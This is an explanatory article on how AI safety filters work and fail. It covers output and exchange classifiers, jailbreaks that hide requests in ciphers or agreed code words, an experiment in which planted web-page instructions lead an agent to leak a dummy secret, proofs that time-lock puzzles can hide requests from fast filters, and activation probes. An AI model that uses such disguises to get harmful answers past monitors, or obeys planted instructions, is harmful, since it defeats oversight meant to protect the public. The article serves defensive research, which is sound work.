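Suppose a service forbids cake recipes, and a user gets one in Base64. The output classifier has a fair chance of catching it, because the answer contains everything needed to decode it. The classifier's builders can use the same remedies as for encoded requests, such as a decoder or a larger model.

Suppose the user and the model first agree that "snow" means flour, "the river" means milk and "stones" means eggs. The model then writes, "Drop two stones into the river, then let the snow fall slowly." On its own, this could be a line from a fairy tale, and with a different word list it could mean something else. A classifier that sees only this sentence can't recover the recipe, however well it is trained, because the word list is in the request.

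Many disguises are easier to deal with than code words. Decoding a cipher that swaps letters may require a key from the request, but the enciphered text doesn't look like ordinary writing, so a classifier can at least flag it as unreadable. A long answer also contains statistical clues to the key, such as which letter is most common. Code words produce fluent, innocent-looking prose, which a classifier has no reason to flag.

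Cunningham and colleagues note that a reader can decode many disguised answers without seeing the request. How well a classifier does this depends on its size and training. The next section covers proofs about transformations that a filter has never seen.

### What the disguise costs the attacker

Disguising an answer uses capacity that the model could otherwise use to solve the problem. The model has to decode the request, solve the problem and keep to the disguise, and a mistake in any of these steps can spoil the answer.

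Cunningham and colleagues measured the effect on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA's four-option science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right. Under two attacks that scattered the question and disguised the answer, it got 32.3% and 49%. Guessing would give 25%, so the first attack left the model only slightly better than chance. A novice who relied on such answers would usually be wrong and could not tell when.

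Neither attack used a disguise that can be understood only by reading the request, so these figures don't show how much damage code words do. Cunningham and colleagues also found little reassurance in them. Because one attack did much less damage than the other, they expect attackers to find others that do even less.

Nikolić and colleagues measured an even wider spread in 2025, with accuracy falling by anything from almost nothing to 92%. Attacks that got past refusals equally often could differ greatly in how much they damaged the answers. Larger models did no better, as most attacks caused similar losses in the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

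*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Anthropic, May 2026) reached the opposite conclusion about stronger models. The table gives its results on GPQA Diamond, averaged over 28 jailbreaks.

| Model | Normal accuracy | Accuracy under jailbreaks | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 18% |
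| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 92.4% | 87.3% | 6% |

Most of the improvement in the last row comes from extra reasoning time, since the model is the same as in the row above. Even when jailbroken, this version of Opus 4.6 scored higher than a non-jailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests in the study.

The two studies disagree partly because they used different attacks. In the 2025 study, the attacks that most reduced answer quality used a second language model to rewrite the request or place it in an invented situation, which can distract a large model as well as a small one. Most of the jailbreaks in the 2026 study were ciphers, which preserve the whole question for any model that can decode them. The 2026 study also tried ten ways of prompting for each jailbreak and kept the best result, as a patient attacker would.

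The loss may also depend on how much reasoning a task needs. In the 2026 study, the average loss was 12.0% on the test that needed the least reasoning and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which needed the most. This is only weak evidence because the study used just five tests, and Nikolić and colleagues saw no such pattern when they gave a model increasingly difficult mathematics problems.

Working in disguise seems to reduce a model's performance more on long tasks than on single questions. Anthropic's researchers gave a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training 30 biology research tasks that involved web searches and delegating work to other copies of the model. At first, the model decoded its instructions once and did everything else in plain text, which any monitor could have read. When the researchers pressed it to use the cipher throughout, it still slipped into plain text in at least a quarter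 of its turns with every cipher. Across nine jailbreaks, five of them ciphers, its score fell by an average of 40%, compared with 8% to 15% when it answered single questions.

The researchers call this result preliminary, and a better-designed attack might lose less, but it suggests that disguising requests hinders misuse more in long projects than in questions about single facts. For single questions, this protection is already small with the strongest model in the study, and *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* advises developers not to rely on it when they argue that a model is safe.

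### How an exchange classifier works

Cunningham and colleagues responded to the two classes of attack by replacing the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier. It works in three steps:

1. It reads the request alone and can block it before the model answers.
2. While the model writes, it takes the answer in small batches of tokens and scores each batch together with everything that came before, including the request.
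3. If a score crosses the threshold, the service stops the answer.

An output classifier computes s(y₁…y_t) from the first t tokens of the answer. An exchange classifier also takes the request x as input and computes s(x, y₁…y_t). The service stores the computations for the request and reuses them, so the classifier doesn't have to reprocess a long conversation for every batch.

A classifier that sees the request as well as the answer has the word list, so it can connect "snow" in the answer with the sentence that defined it as flour and recognize the fairy tale as a recipe. The attacker could define the code less openly, for example through a riddle, but the request must still contain enough for the guarded model to work out the code. A classifier of similar ability has a reasonable chance of working it out too, though a much weaker one might not.

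Reconstruction attacks become easier to catch for another reason. The model often starts its answer by reassembling the question, and the result tends to resemble the ciphers that Anthropic's input classifiers were already trained to block. An attack that looked harmless at step 1 can therefore be detected at step 2.

Perhaps because of this overlap, the exchange classifier needed no training of its own. Cunningham and colleagues ran an ordinary input classifier, trained from Claude 3.5 Haiku, on the request and answer together.

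### The first comparison

Cunningham and colleagues tested the exchange classifier the same way as the older system, with paid attackers and eight questions about weapons. They counted a strategy as a serious vulnerability if it got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of the questions.

| | Separate input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
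| Guarded model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 |
| Attack queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| Serious vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| The same per 100,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Strategies that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Reported time to find one of these | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Computing needed, relative to the older system | 1 | 1.5 |

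The rate of serious vulnerabilities fell by a little over half, with no rise in wrongful refusals. But the numbers are small. The testers found two vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, compared with about four expected at the older system's rate. If the two systems were equally hard to break, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities found would be in the exchange classifier. Luck is probably not the whole explanation, because the successors, which use less compute and also read both sides of the exchange, had similar or lower rates over many more queries.

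The drop from four universal attacks to one is even weaker evidence, because at the older rate the smaller number of queries would have produced 1.3. The 100 hours is longer than the earlier average of 27 hours, but it's one person's or team's own estimate for a single attack.

The systems also guarded different models. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this affected the result much, because robustness in the 2025 tests depended mainly on the classifiers. Any effect could have gone in either direction. A newer model may refuse more attacks by itself, but it may also give better answers in disguised form, which makes a successful attack more likely to reach the pass mark.

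The classifiers also differ in size, which is a bigger problem for the comparison. In the older system, a model smaller than Haiku read the answers. The exchange classifier is a Haiku-sized model and reads both sides, which is why it needs about 50% more computing. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model's size rather than its access to the request. Testing a Haiku-sized classifier that reads only the answer would have separated the two effects, but Cunningham and colleagues report no such test. They also give no separate results for reconstruction and obfuscation, so we can't tell which of the two became harder.

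The May 2026 study shows more clearly which disguises such a classifier can handle. The researchers applied their 28 jailbreaks to 25 harmful prompts and scored the resulting exchanges with Anthropic's latest classifier at the time. Most of the jailbreaks got almost nothing past it. A few complex ciphers got between 52% and 92% of the prompts through, but they reduced the model's performance on harmless questions by about a third. The test counted every exchange the classifier didn't block, so some of those may have been useless to an attacker.

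A much more successful attack used an automated search to find strings of text that mislead the classifier but leave the question in plain language. With these strings, 92% to 100% of the prompts got through, and Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning lost only about 2% of its performance.

Unlike an output classifier, an exchange classifier reads the attacker's own words and can be misled by them. Running an output classifier alongside it would restore some of the lost protection. Cunningham and colleagues mention this option but tested the exchange classifier alone.

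### When a filter knows the secret and still misses it

Code words defeat an output classifier partly because harm is hard to define. A password is well defined, so a filter can search for its exact text, but the experiment by Deep and colleagues could not show whether that search still works when the model rewrites the password.

Rahman and Kim (2026) tested this in August 2026 in *The Framing Gap*. They used agents, language models that can use tools, for example to open web pages and send data. They gave their agent a dummy secret and orders to send it only to one trusted address. The agent then read a web page where an attacker had planted instructions to send the secret elsewhere. The tools only recorded what the agent tried to do, so nothing left the computer.

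The first filter blocked any message to an untrusted destination that contained the exact secret. The second filter decoded common encodings before searching for the secret. The table shows how often the secret leaked when the agent ran on GPT-4o, with 20 trials for each form.

| Form of the secret | No filter | Exact search | Decoding, then search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 40% | 0% | 0% |
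| Five encodings that the second filter could undo | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Three encodings that it could not undo | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The exact search stopped none of the encoded leaks. Over the plain text and the first five encodings together, it reduced leaks only from 56.7% to 50.0%. The second filter, which decodes before searching, stopped every leak in the encodings that Rahman and Kim had planned for, but none in the ciphers it had no decoder for. The 33% in the last row comes from one of these ciphers, which leaked in every trial. The other two never leaked, even without a filter.

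The model's limited ability to write encoded text gave some protection, as it does with disguised answers. When asked directly to encode the secret, GPT-4o wrote five of the six encodings correctly every time and failed every time with the sixth. Defenders can't rely on this limit for long, because newer models can write more encodings.

Two other defences worked without examining the text. The first blocked every message to an address that wasn't on a list of permitted destinations, which also stops honest messages to new addresses. In the second, Rahman and Kim divided the agent in two. One part decided what to send but never saw the web page, and the other read the page but never held the secret. The divided agent kept 90% of its usefulness in a small test on Llama 3.1. Neither defence let the secret out in the main tests, as their design implies. These results apply to an agent that takes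 a single step, and Rahman and Kim did not test an attacker who sends the secret in pieces over several messages.

### Following the data instead of reading it

Some agents have to write to new addresses and also need the private data for their work, so neither defence suits them. For these agents, Rahman and Kim recommend tracking the secret from where it enters, although they did not test this. The technique, called information-flow control, is much older than language models.

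Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system of this kind built at Microsoft. A program outside the model attaches a label to every piece of data the agent handles. For confidential data, the label can list the people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces a and b, the result gets the label

readers(a and b) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

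which means that only people allowed to read both may read the result. If Ann and Bob may read an e-mail, and Bob and Carla may read a report, a summary of the two may go only to Bob. Before the agent sends anything, a fixed rule compares the recipient with the list.

Once the agent has read the e-mail, the program labels whatever the agent writes next as derived from the e-mail, whether that is a summary, a poem or a string of Base64. The label doesn't depend on what the text looks like, so the attacker gains nothing by using a new cipher.

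The drawback is that labels spread. An agent that has read one private e-mail may no longer be able to tell a stranger what time the shop opens, because the program treats the reply as if it could contain something from the e-mail. FIDES limits this by storing some data where the model can pass it on without reading it, which keeps the label off the model's later messages. On AgentDojo, a standard collection of agent tasks and attacks, FIDES stopped every attack that relied on planted instructions, provided its rules suited the tasks. With GPT-4o, it also completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same kind of rules. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) still lists slow running as a problem for such systems, and calls for principled ways to relax labels when that is safe.

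A system that controls information by label may still have to read the text if its label rules are relaxed. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) built FlowSeal, which labels private records by owner and intercepts every message an agent sends out. If the agent has seen protected records and the recipient is neither approved nor banned, a separate language model checks the message against those records to decide whether it reveals anything. Shim and colleagues prove that no protected information gets out unless this check makes a mistake.

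In their tests, between 0% and 3.3% of the private items leaked, and the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. Like an exchange classifier, the final check reads the message beside the material needed to interpret it, and it may share that classifier's weakness against a disguise it can't follow. Shim and colleagues' attacks mostly passed off disclosure as routine work, so the low leak rate is weaker evidence of how well the check would handle new ciphers.

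Tracking works for secrets because they enter the agent at a known point, such as a file or an e-mail, where a program can label them. But dangerous knowledge from pretraining is spread through the same parameters that produce every other answer, so a label for it would have to cover everything the model writes. To stop a model from explaining how to build a weapon, a service still needs a check that can recognise the explanation, disguised or not.

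## What the impossibility proofs show about filters

Two groups of researchers have proved mathematically that, under certain conditions, no filter can recognise every way of disguising a request. Many real filters don't meet those conditions, so the proofs don't apply to them.

### When any answer could be a code

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from the premise that an encrypted copy of a forbidden text should also be forbidden if the recipient can decrypt it, which is hard to dispute. Formally, if x is forbidden, g is a reversible transformation, and the user knows its inverse g⁻¹, then g(x) is forbidden as well.

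They also assume that the model can apply any such transformation to its answer without error when a user explains how. The theorem then concerns a filter that sees only the answer and doesn't know which transformations the user can undo. If Σⁿ is the set of all strings of at most n tokens, the set P of permitted answers must satisfy

P = ∅ or P = Σⁿ

so the filter has to block everything or allow everything.

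The proof is easiest to follow with a model that can write only four strings, "tea", "rain", "moss" and "cake", on a service that forbids only "cake".

1. Let g swap "cake" and "tea" and leave the other two strings alone. Applying the swap again undoes it.
2. By assumption, the model can apply g, so its answer "cake" can reach the user as "tea".
3. A filter that sees "tea" can't tell whether the model meant tea or swapped it for "cake". The user may know the swap, so the rule requires the filter to block "tea".
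4. Swapping "cake" with "rain" or "moss" gives the same result for those strings, so nothing is left to permit.

The filter can avoid this only by permitting "cake" too. The general proof uses the same argument for groups of permitted and forbidden strings of equal size.

The third step is the questionable one, because it goes from what the user may know to what the filter must block. Suppose the model writes "tea" a million times and means cake in 200 of them. No filter that reads only the answer can pick out the 200, because the texts are identical. But a filter that allows "tea" is right 99.98% of the time. The theorem rules out certainty but gives no error rate for ordinary traffic or attackers.

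Its assumptions are also strong. Models make mistakes when they encode text, and their answers often get worse, although a model that can run code could encrypt its text exactly. Attackers usually don't know which answers a filter permits, so they would have to use a general cipher, whose output looks like gibberish instead of "tea". In the published version, *Position* (2024), Glukhov and colleagues suggest exploiting this by allowing only answers from a pre-approved list, though a model restricted this way would be far less useful. With 1,000 approved strings of 20 letters, a random string of that length would match one about once in 20 trillion trillion tries.

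The theorem also doesn't apply to a check that reads the request along with the answer, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. Such a check could read the instructions for the swap. They describe a way to hide the key even then, using an established cryptographic method that lets two parties agree on a secret while an eavesdropper reads every message between them. If a user and a model did this, an exchange classifier could read the whole conversation and still be unable to decrypt the answer. It could, however, detect that they were setting up a code and block the conversation for that reason, as Anthropic's input classifiers are trained to do.

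For program code, Glukhov and colleagues rely on Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program behaves in a forbidden way. The theorem limits checks on requests as well as answers. But it strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, and it doesn't show that attackers can find the undecidable cases. The same limit applies to virus scanners, which still catch a great deal of malware.

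### Splitting a task into permitted pieces

Glukhov and colleagues' second argument concerns decomposition, which they call mosaic prompting. They write a forbidden text w as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where each eᵢ is a permitted piece and S is the structure that joins them. If a service forbids cake recipes, a user can ask in one conversation how to beat eggs, in another how to line a tin, and in a third how hot an oven should be for sponge. Their own example is ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Its parts are functions that each have ordinary uses.

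A perfect classifier would pass all of these answers, because each is permitted. Decomposition therefore defeats any check that evaluates each exchange alone, even one that also examines the request or the model's activations. In a reconstruction attack, by contrast, the pieces come together within one conversation, and a good enough classifier could detect this. A company could look for patterns across a user's conversations, but the user can spread the questions over several accounts or several companies' models.

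Decomposition is limited because the user has to know S. A model that will write any letter of the alphabet supplies every piece of every forbidden text, but only someone who already has the text can put the letters in order. Novices, who need the most help, are also the least likely to know which pieces to ask for. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the danger has to be judged case by case. They also cite work in which people built phishing websites this way, so the method works for some tasks.

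The argument applies even to a filter that permits only two answers, such as "yes" and "no". A user could still have the model convey a forbidden text one binary digit at a time, in separate conversations. At eight digits per character, a text of 3,000 characters would take 24,000 conversations, and the model would have to produce the same hidden text each time. So no filter on answers can block every forbidden text unless it permits only one answer. The attack would be slow, and anyone who looked at the requests would easily notice it.

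### Time-lock puzzles

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that check the request. *Unread or Unenforced?* cites its impossibility result to explain why small filters miss encodings. The result relies on a time-lock puzzle, which anyone can make quickly but which takes a set amount of computing time to solve. Cryptographers proposed these puzzles in 1996 as a way of sending messages to the future.

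The maker picks two large primes p and q, multiplies them to get n, and chooses a number r. The solution is

f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. To find it, a solver squares r, takes the remainder, squares that, and so on, t times. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so adding more computers doesn't help. The maker, who knows p and q, has a shortcut and can replace the huge exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

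For example, let p = 5, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 1,000, so n is 55. The solver has to square 1,000 times. The maker works out that 2^1000 leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 4 × 10 = 40, and then that 2^16 leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 55. That takes fewer than 20 multiplications and gives the same solution, 31. (With numbers this small the remainders soon repeat, and anyone can factor 55, so real puzzles use primes with hundreds of digits.)

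### Prompts that a much faster filter cannot recognise

A language model needs random digits to pick each token from its probabilities. Ball and colleagues' construction replaces these digits with a locked message:

1. The attacker makes a time-lock puzzle and encrypts a harmful request, using the solution as the key.
2. The attacker processes the puzzle and the encrypted request so that together they look like random digits.
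3. A model that writes innocent prompts uses these digits in place of random ones and produces an innocent-looking prompt, perhaps a question about gardening.
4. The guarded model works back from the prompt to the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

The digits can't always be read directly from the text. If a token has a probability of 3/4, for example, three of the four pairs of binary digits produce it, so the token alone doesn't show which pair the generator used. Ball and colleagues designed a sampling method that carries the unused randomness over to the next token, which makes all the digits recoverable.

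The theorem says that for any model M that takes about t steps per token, and any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are an altered model M′ and a source of disguised prompts such that:

- M′ answers a disguised request almost exactly as M would answer the same request in plain language.
- On innocent prompts, M′ nearly always behaves exactly like M.
- A filter that takes far fewer than t^ε steps, for some fixed ε between 0 and 1, can do hardly better than chance at telling disguised prompts from innocent ones.

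The last condition requires a very large gap in computing time. If ε were 1/2 and the model took a trillion steps, the filter would have to take far fewer than a million. The theorem doesn't cover a filter that takes a tenth or a hundredth of the model's time. In the final version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), Ball and colleagues note that the newest Llama Guard, with about 12 billion parameters, is much smaller than leading models. This size difference makes the theorem relevant to such filters by analogy, but it doesn't establish that the gap in computing time is large enough for the theorem to apply.

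M′ is also an unusual model, because someone has to build it to look for hidden puzzles. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) say so explicitly in *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch, who co-wrote the paper. The theorem shows only that someone could construct a model that a fast filter fails to protect, not that a given deployed model can be jailbroken.

Ball and colleagues reply that a regulator, for example, may have to filter a model without being able to inspect it. A filter guaranteed to work would then have to work for every possible model, so one counterexample is enough to rule out such a guarantee. This is a good argument for the regulator's case, but it is weaker for a company guarding a model it trained itself, because the company has better reason to believe that the model contains no hidden puzzle-solver.

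The theorem also does not apply to checks on the answer. M′ answers the hidden request as M would answer it in plain language, so the harmful answer can be readable text.

### Answers whose harm is hard to compute

Ball and colleagues therefore needed a separate theorem for outputs. In this theorem, the filter reads both the prompt and the answer, as an exchange classifier does. It may have more computing power than the model, as long as its running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They prove that for every model M there are an altered model M′ and a measure of harm H′ such that no filter of this kind can tell the harmful answers of M′ from the harmless answers of M.

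The construction hides a time-lock puzzle in the answer. H′ solves the puzzle and scores what is inside, which may take far longer than the model or the filter can run. Neither can query H′. Ball and colleagues think of H′ as the world eventually revealing the consequences. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

They also say that if harm is easy to recognise, an output filter is trivial to build. A readable recipe for a forbidden cake is much closer to that easy case than to the plan with hidden consequences. The theorem therefore doesn't undermine the argument for checking readable answers, though it applies to some disguised ones. The final version concludes that an output filter can fail when it has less computing power than whoever uses the answer. For example, a user who runs a computer on one answer for a day has 86,400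 times as long as a filter that must decide in a second.

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, object that the theorem changes the definition of harm along with the model. In effect, M′ sends H′ a secret message that the filter can't read, and H′ then classifies the answer as harmful. In their own framework, the standard for a good answer stays fixed. The theorem still holds, because it states only that such a pair exists. But the objection means the theorem can't show that filters must fail for a definition of harm that a company has already chosen.

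Villa and colleagues also prove that combining two models, each secure for its own standard, produces a system that is secure for both. A "creative" model proposes answers that meet one standard, such as helpfulness, and a "boring" model accepts or rejects each answer by another, such as harmlessness. This supports the common practice of separating the model from its filter, but the proof assumes a secure filter and doesn't show how to build one. They add, citing Ball and colleagues, that the filter may need to be about as complex as the model.

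### How much a contrived example proves

Ball and colleagues anticipate the objection that their models are artificial. They reply that in cryptography, weaknesses that at first looked contrived have repeatedly led to real attacks. Their example is a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that people regarded as a theoretical edge case until attackers used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million. One case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, but it is a good reason not to dismiss a weakness just because the first example of it is strange.

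As more direct evidence, Ball and colleagues report that other researchers, inspired by the puzzles, hid requests behind a smaller amount of computation and got past the built-in safeguards of chat models from Google, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral. In Ball and colleagues' own small tests, most of the simple ciphers got more jailbreak prompts past two guards. These results are weaker evidence for the theorem, because a filter with the right decoder could undo such ciphers almost at once. The attacks on the chat models show that exploiting a guard's smaller computing budget works in practice, but only the full construction guarantees that no fast filter could catch the attack.

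Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that safety training usually makes harmful answers less likely but not impossible, and that a filter with a limited budget will then miss some of them. When they tried to measure this limit, the rate of harmful answers fell as they let the filters make more queries, then levelled off above zero. This is weak evidence for a fundamental limit, because they used keywords to decide which answers were harmful, and some of their filters did too. The remaining rate may partly reflect mistakes in the keyword lists.

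### What the proofs assume about cryptography

The table compares the theorems, including two further results from Ball and colleagues in which the attacker and the model cooperate more closely.

| Theorem | Cryptographic assumption | Filters it covers |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing theorem of Glukhov and colleagues | None | Any that read only the answer |
| Disguised prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist | Any that are much faster than the model |
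| Disguised prompts, when the user and the model share a secret key | One-way functions exist | Any that read the prompt and run in polynomial time |
| Disguised prompts, when the model has a public key | Public-key encryption exists | Any that read the prompt and run in polynomial time |
| Answers whose harm is hard to compute | Time-lock puzzles exist | Any that run in polynomial time, even with more computing power than the model |

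A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on such functions, so assuming they exist is a mild assumption. Public-key encryption lets anyone encrypt a message that only the holder of a private key can read. The final version of the paper also assumes that one-way functions exist in the first prompt theorem, to make the puzzles look random.

Time-lock puzzles need a more specific assumption, that nobody can speed up repeated squaring without knowing p and q. Cryptographers have studied this problem for decades but have not proved that it is hard. A fast way to factor n would break the puzzle, because a filter could then use the maker's shortcut. Large quantum computers could factor n quickly. Ball and colleagues point to newer time-lock puzzles based on learning with errors, a problem that cryptographers expect to withstand quantum computers.

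A method that breaks keys of one fixed size would not affect the theorems, because the attacker can choose larger primes. Nor would a faster algorithm for some other hard problem, unless it also sped up factoring or repeated squaring, or made one-way functions easy to reverse. Against polynomial-time filters, the assumptions would also hold if the best algorithm were faster than exponential time but slower than any polynomial. A polynomial-time factoring algorithm would remove the basis for the original puzzle, but it would not affect the all-or-nothing theorem, which needs no cryptography, or make it easier for a small filter to read an unfamiliar cipher.

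### Requests, answers and the model's internals

The two groups put the main difficulty in different places, largely because they let the filter read different sides of the exchange. Glukhov and colleagues' strictest theorem is about answers, and they prove no equivalent for requests. Ball and colleagues' main theorem is about requests, and they suggest that output filters may be easier to build because they have more information. Checking both requests and answers removes the conditions of the all-or-nothing theorem and of the first prompt theorem, but the output theorem and the problem of decomposition remain.

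They also disagree about looking inside the model. Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering requires access to the model's internals and about as much computing power as the model, and they want government auditors to have that access. This conclusion goes beyond the proofs, which show that some filters without these advantages fail but not that a filter with them would succeed. Marinov and Fitzgerald note that even an equally powerful filter might miss prompts designed to evade it.

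Glukhov and colleagues left internal checks out of their analysis. They expect a model's internal states to be at best an imperfect proxy for a text's meaning, and open to attack like other machine learning methods. Neither group tested an activation probe. A probe has the inside access that Ball and colleagues call for, and although it has very little computing power, it can use the results of the model's computation. In Ball and colleagues' construction, the guarded model has to decrypt the hidden request before answering it, so a probe would at least have access to the internal states where the request is no longer disguised.

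## Probes that read the model's internal activations

To answer a request in Base64 or a new cipher, a model has to work out what the request means, and it does this in its activations. An activation probe can use the decoded meaning without doing any decoding itself. In principle, this avoids the main weakness of a separate filter, which may be worse than the guarded model at reading an encoding.

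### Why a probe might not need to know the encoding

The simplest probe computes a weighted sum. If φ(x) is the list of activations for a request x, the probe's score is

z = w · φ(x) + b

Here w holds one weight per activation, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. One can picture w as a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, and z as how far a text lies in that direction.

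An encoded request e(x) produces different activations from the plain one, if only because the model also keeps track of the letters in front of it. The probe ignores the encoding if these differences hardly change the weighted sum:

w · φ(e(x)) ≈ w · φ(x)

A probe trained on plain requests can reliably catch encoded ones only if the model decodes them and represents their meaning in much the same way as it would in plain text. The first condition holds for any cipher that is useful to an attacker, but nothing guarantees the second. The probe also learns whatever pattern separates the harmful training examples from the harmless ones, and that pattern may reflect the harm or only the vocabulary.

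A probe on the request reads the activations while the model processes the user's text, often just at the last token, and classifies the request before the answer starts. But a model may decode a difficult cipher only in part while reading it and work out the rest as it writes. A probe on the answer runs at every token the model writes, so it can detect a meaning that emerges late. The activations at those tokens also draw on the request, which makes such a probe a kind of exchange classifier. If the model writes "snow" to mean flour, its activations probably have to represent flour somewhere for the recipe to be correct.

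### How Anthropic trains its probe

Cunningham and colleagues built a probe of the second kind, which scores the answer as the model writes it. At each token t, software joins the activations from all the model's layers into one long list ψ_t. The probe turns this list into a score and then, with the sigmoid function σ, into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

z_t = W · ψ_t + b, p_t = σ(z_t)

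Training adjusts only W and b and leaves the guarded model as it is. Two changes to this basic recipe made a large difference.

One is to average the scores of the latest 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

A word such as "toxic" can score high in a harmless sentence. Suppose it scores 6 and the 15 tokens before it score −2 each. The word alone would give a probability of 99.8%, but the average score is (6 − 30)/16 = −1.5, which gives only 18%, so the service would let the answer continue.

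The other change concerns the labels, which cover whole exchanges. Suppose two answers open with the same paragraph about laboratory safety, but only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. The paragraph then appears in training once labelled harmful (1) and once labelled harmless (0). Ordinary training minimises its loss by scoring the paragraph at 0.5, even though the paragraph itself is harmless. A streaming check that did this would either stop many harmless answers or need a very high threshold.

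To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues weight the loss at each position by the probe's own score:

L = Σ w_t · L_BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), with w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s/τ)

L_BCE is the same binary cross-entropy that Anthropic used for its output classifier, y is the label of the whole exchange, and the second sum runs over all positions s. The weights are a softmax of the scores, so they add up to 1 and are larger at positions with higher scores. When the constant τ is near 0, nearly all the weight goes to the highest-scoring position, and when τ is very large, all positions get nearly equal weight. Cunningham and colleagues set τ to 1.

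For example, if an answer has three positions with averaged scores of −3, −3 and 3 (probabilities of about 5%, 5% and 95%), the weights are 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.995.

| Correct label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.05 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.05 | 3.03 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe did well, because it scored the opening as harmless and gave a high score once the harm appeared. Equal weights would still penalise it heavily for the low scores at the start, while softmax weights barely penalise it. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the end is a false alarm that would have stopped the answer, and softmax weights nearly triple the penalty. Anthropic's older output classifier dealt with the same problem by using its highest score so far, which is close to what this formula does when τ is small.

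In use, the service replaces the 16-token window with a running average. It multiplies the old average by a fixed fraction and adds a share of the new score, so it stores only one number between tokens. The probe also needs very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

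### How well Anthropic's probe did

The researchers trained a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, using labels from a full classifier that they had fine-tuned from the same model. Using more than about a quarter of their training exchanges did not improve the probe.

They tested it on roughly 7,000 exchanges in which human attackers had tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these attackers had contributed to the training data. They compared it with two ordinary exchange classifiers on the same exchanges, one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and one from a model about a third of that size. They set each threshold so that the check would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats.

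The probe that used all layers let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed. It did better than the smaller classifier and almost as well as the one based on Haiku 4.5. Probes that used fewer layers, or lacked the averaging or the softmax weights, did worse. The 1.4% may be slightly too low, because a flag at any point in the answer counted as a successful defence, even if the user could already have read something harmful.

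This is an impressive result for a weighted sum. But the attacks were a fixed collection, so nobody could adapt them to the probe. The results also don't separate encoded attacks from others, so they can't show whether encoding a request affects the probe's output.

The probe also made different mistakes from the other classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues compared how each check ranked the attacks by how suspicious they looked. The probe's ranking agreed less with the Haiku 4.5 classifier's than the two ordinary classifiers' rankings agreed with each other, even though all of them were trained on similar data. An attack that gets past either the probe or the Haiku 4.5 classifier is therefore less likely to get past the other. Anthropic now uses a probe as the first stage of a larger system.

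The probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the ordinary classifiers did. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trace this kind of error partly to the softmax weights, which let a few high-scoring stretches of text determine the result. A biologist's conversation can easily contain a few such stretches, because it uses many words that also occur in harmful requests. Adding more harmless biology to the training data had not solved the problem.

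Their own probe averages the eight highest of the 16-token averages, so several parts of the text have to look harmful. Training also penalizes the probe when its scores on a harmless text jump around. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, it caught about 36% more attacks than earlier streaming probes. On two biology datasets, one of which contained the attacks from Anthropic's testing, it roughly matched a full classifier that the researchers fine-tuned from the same model, Llama 3.1. The probe had 262,000 trainable parameters, compared with about 90 million for the classifier. It still made more mistakes in long specialist conversations, where harmless technical talk can look like sustained planning.

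### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google built to detect people asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyber-attacks. These requests are hard for any filter to identify because security staff ask many of the same questions as criminals. The probes read only the request, using activations from one layer in the middle of the model.

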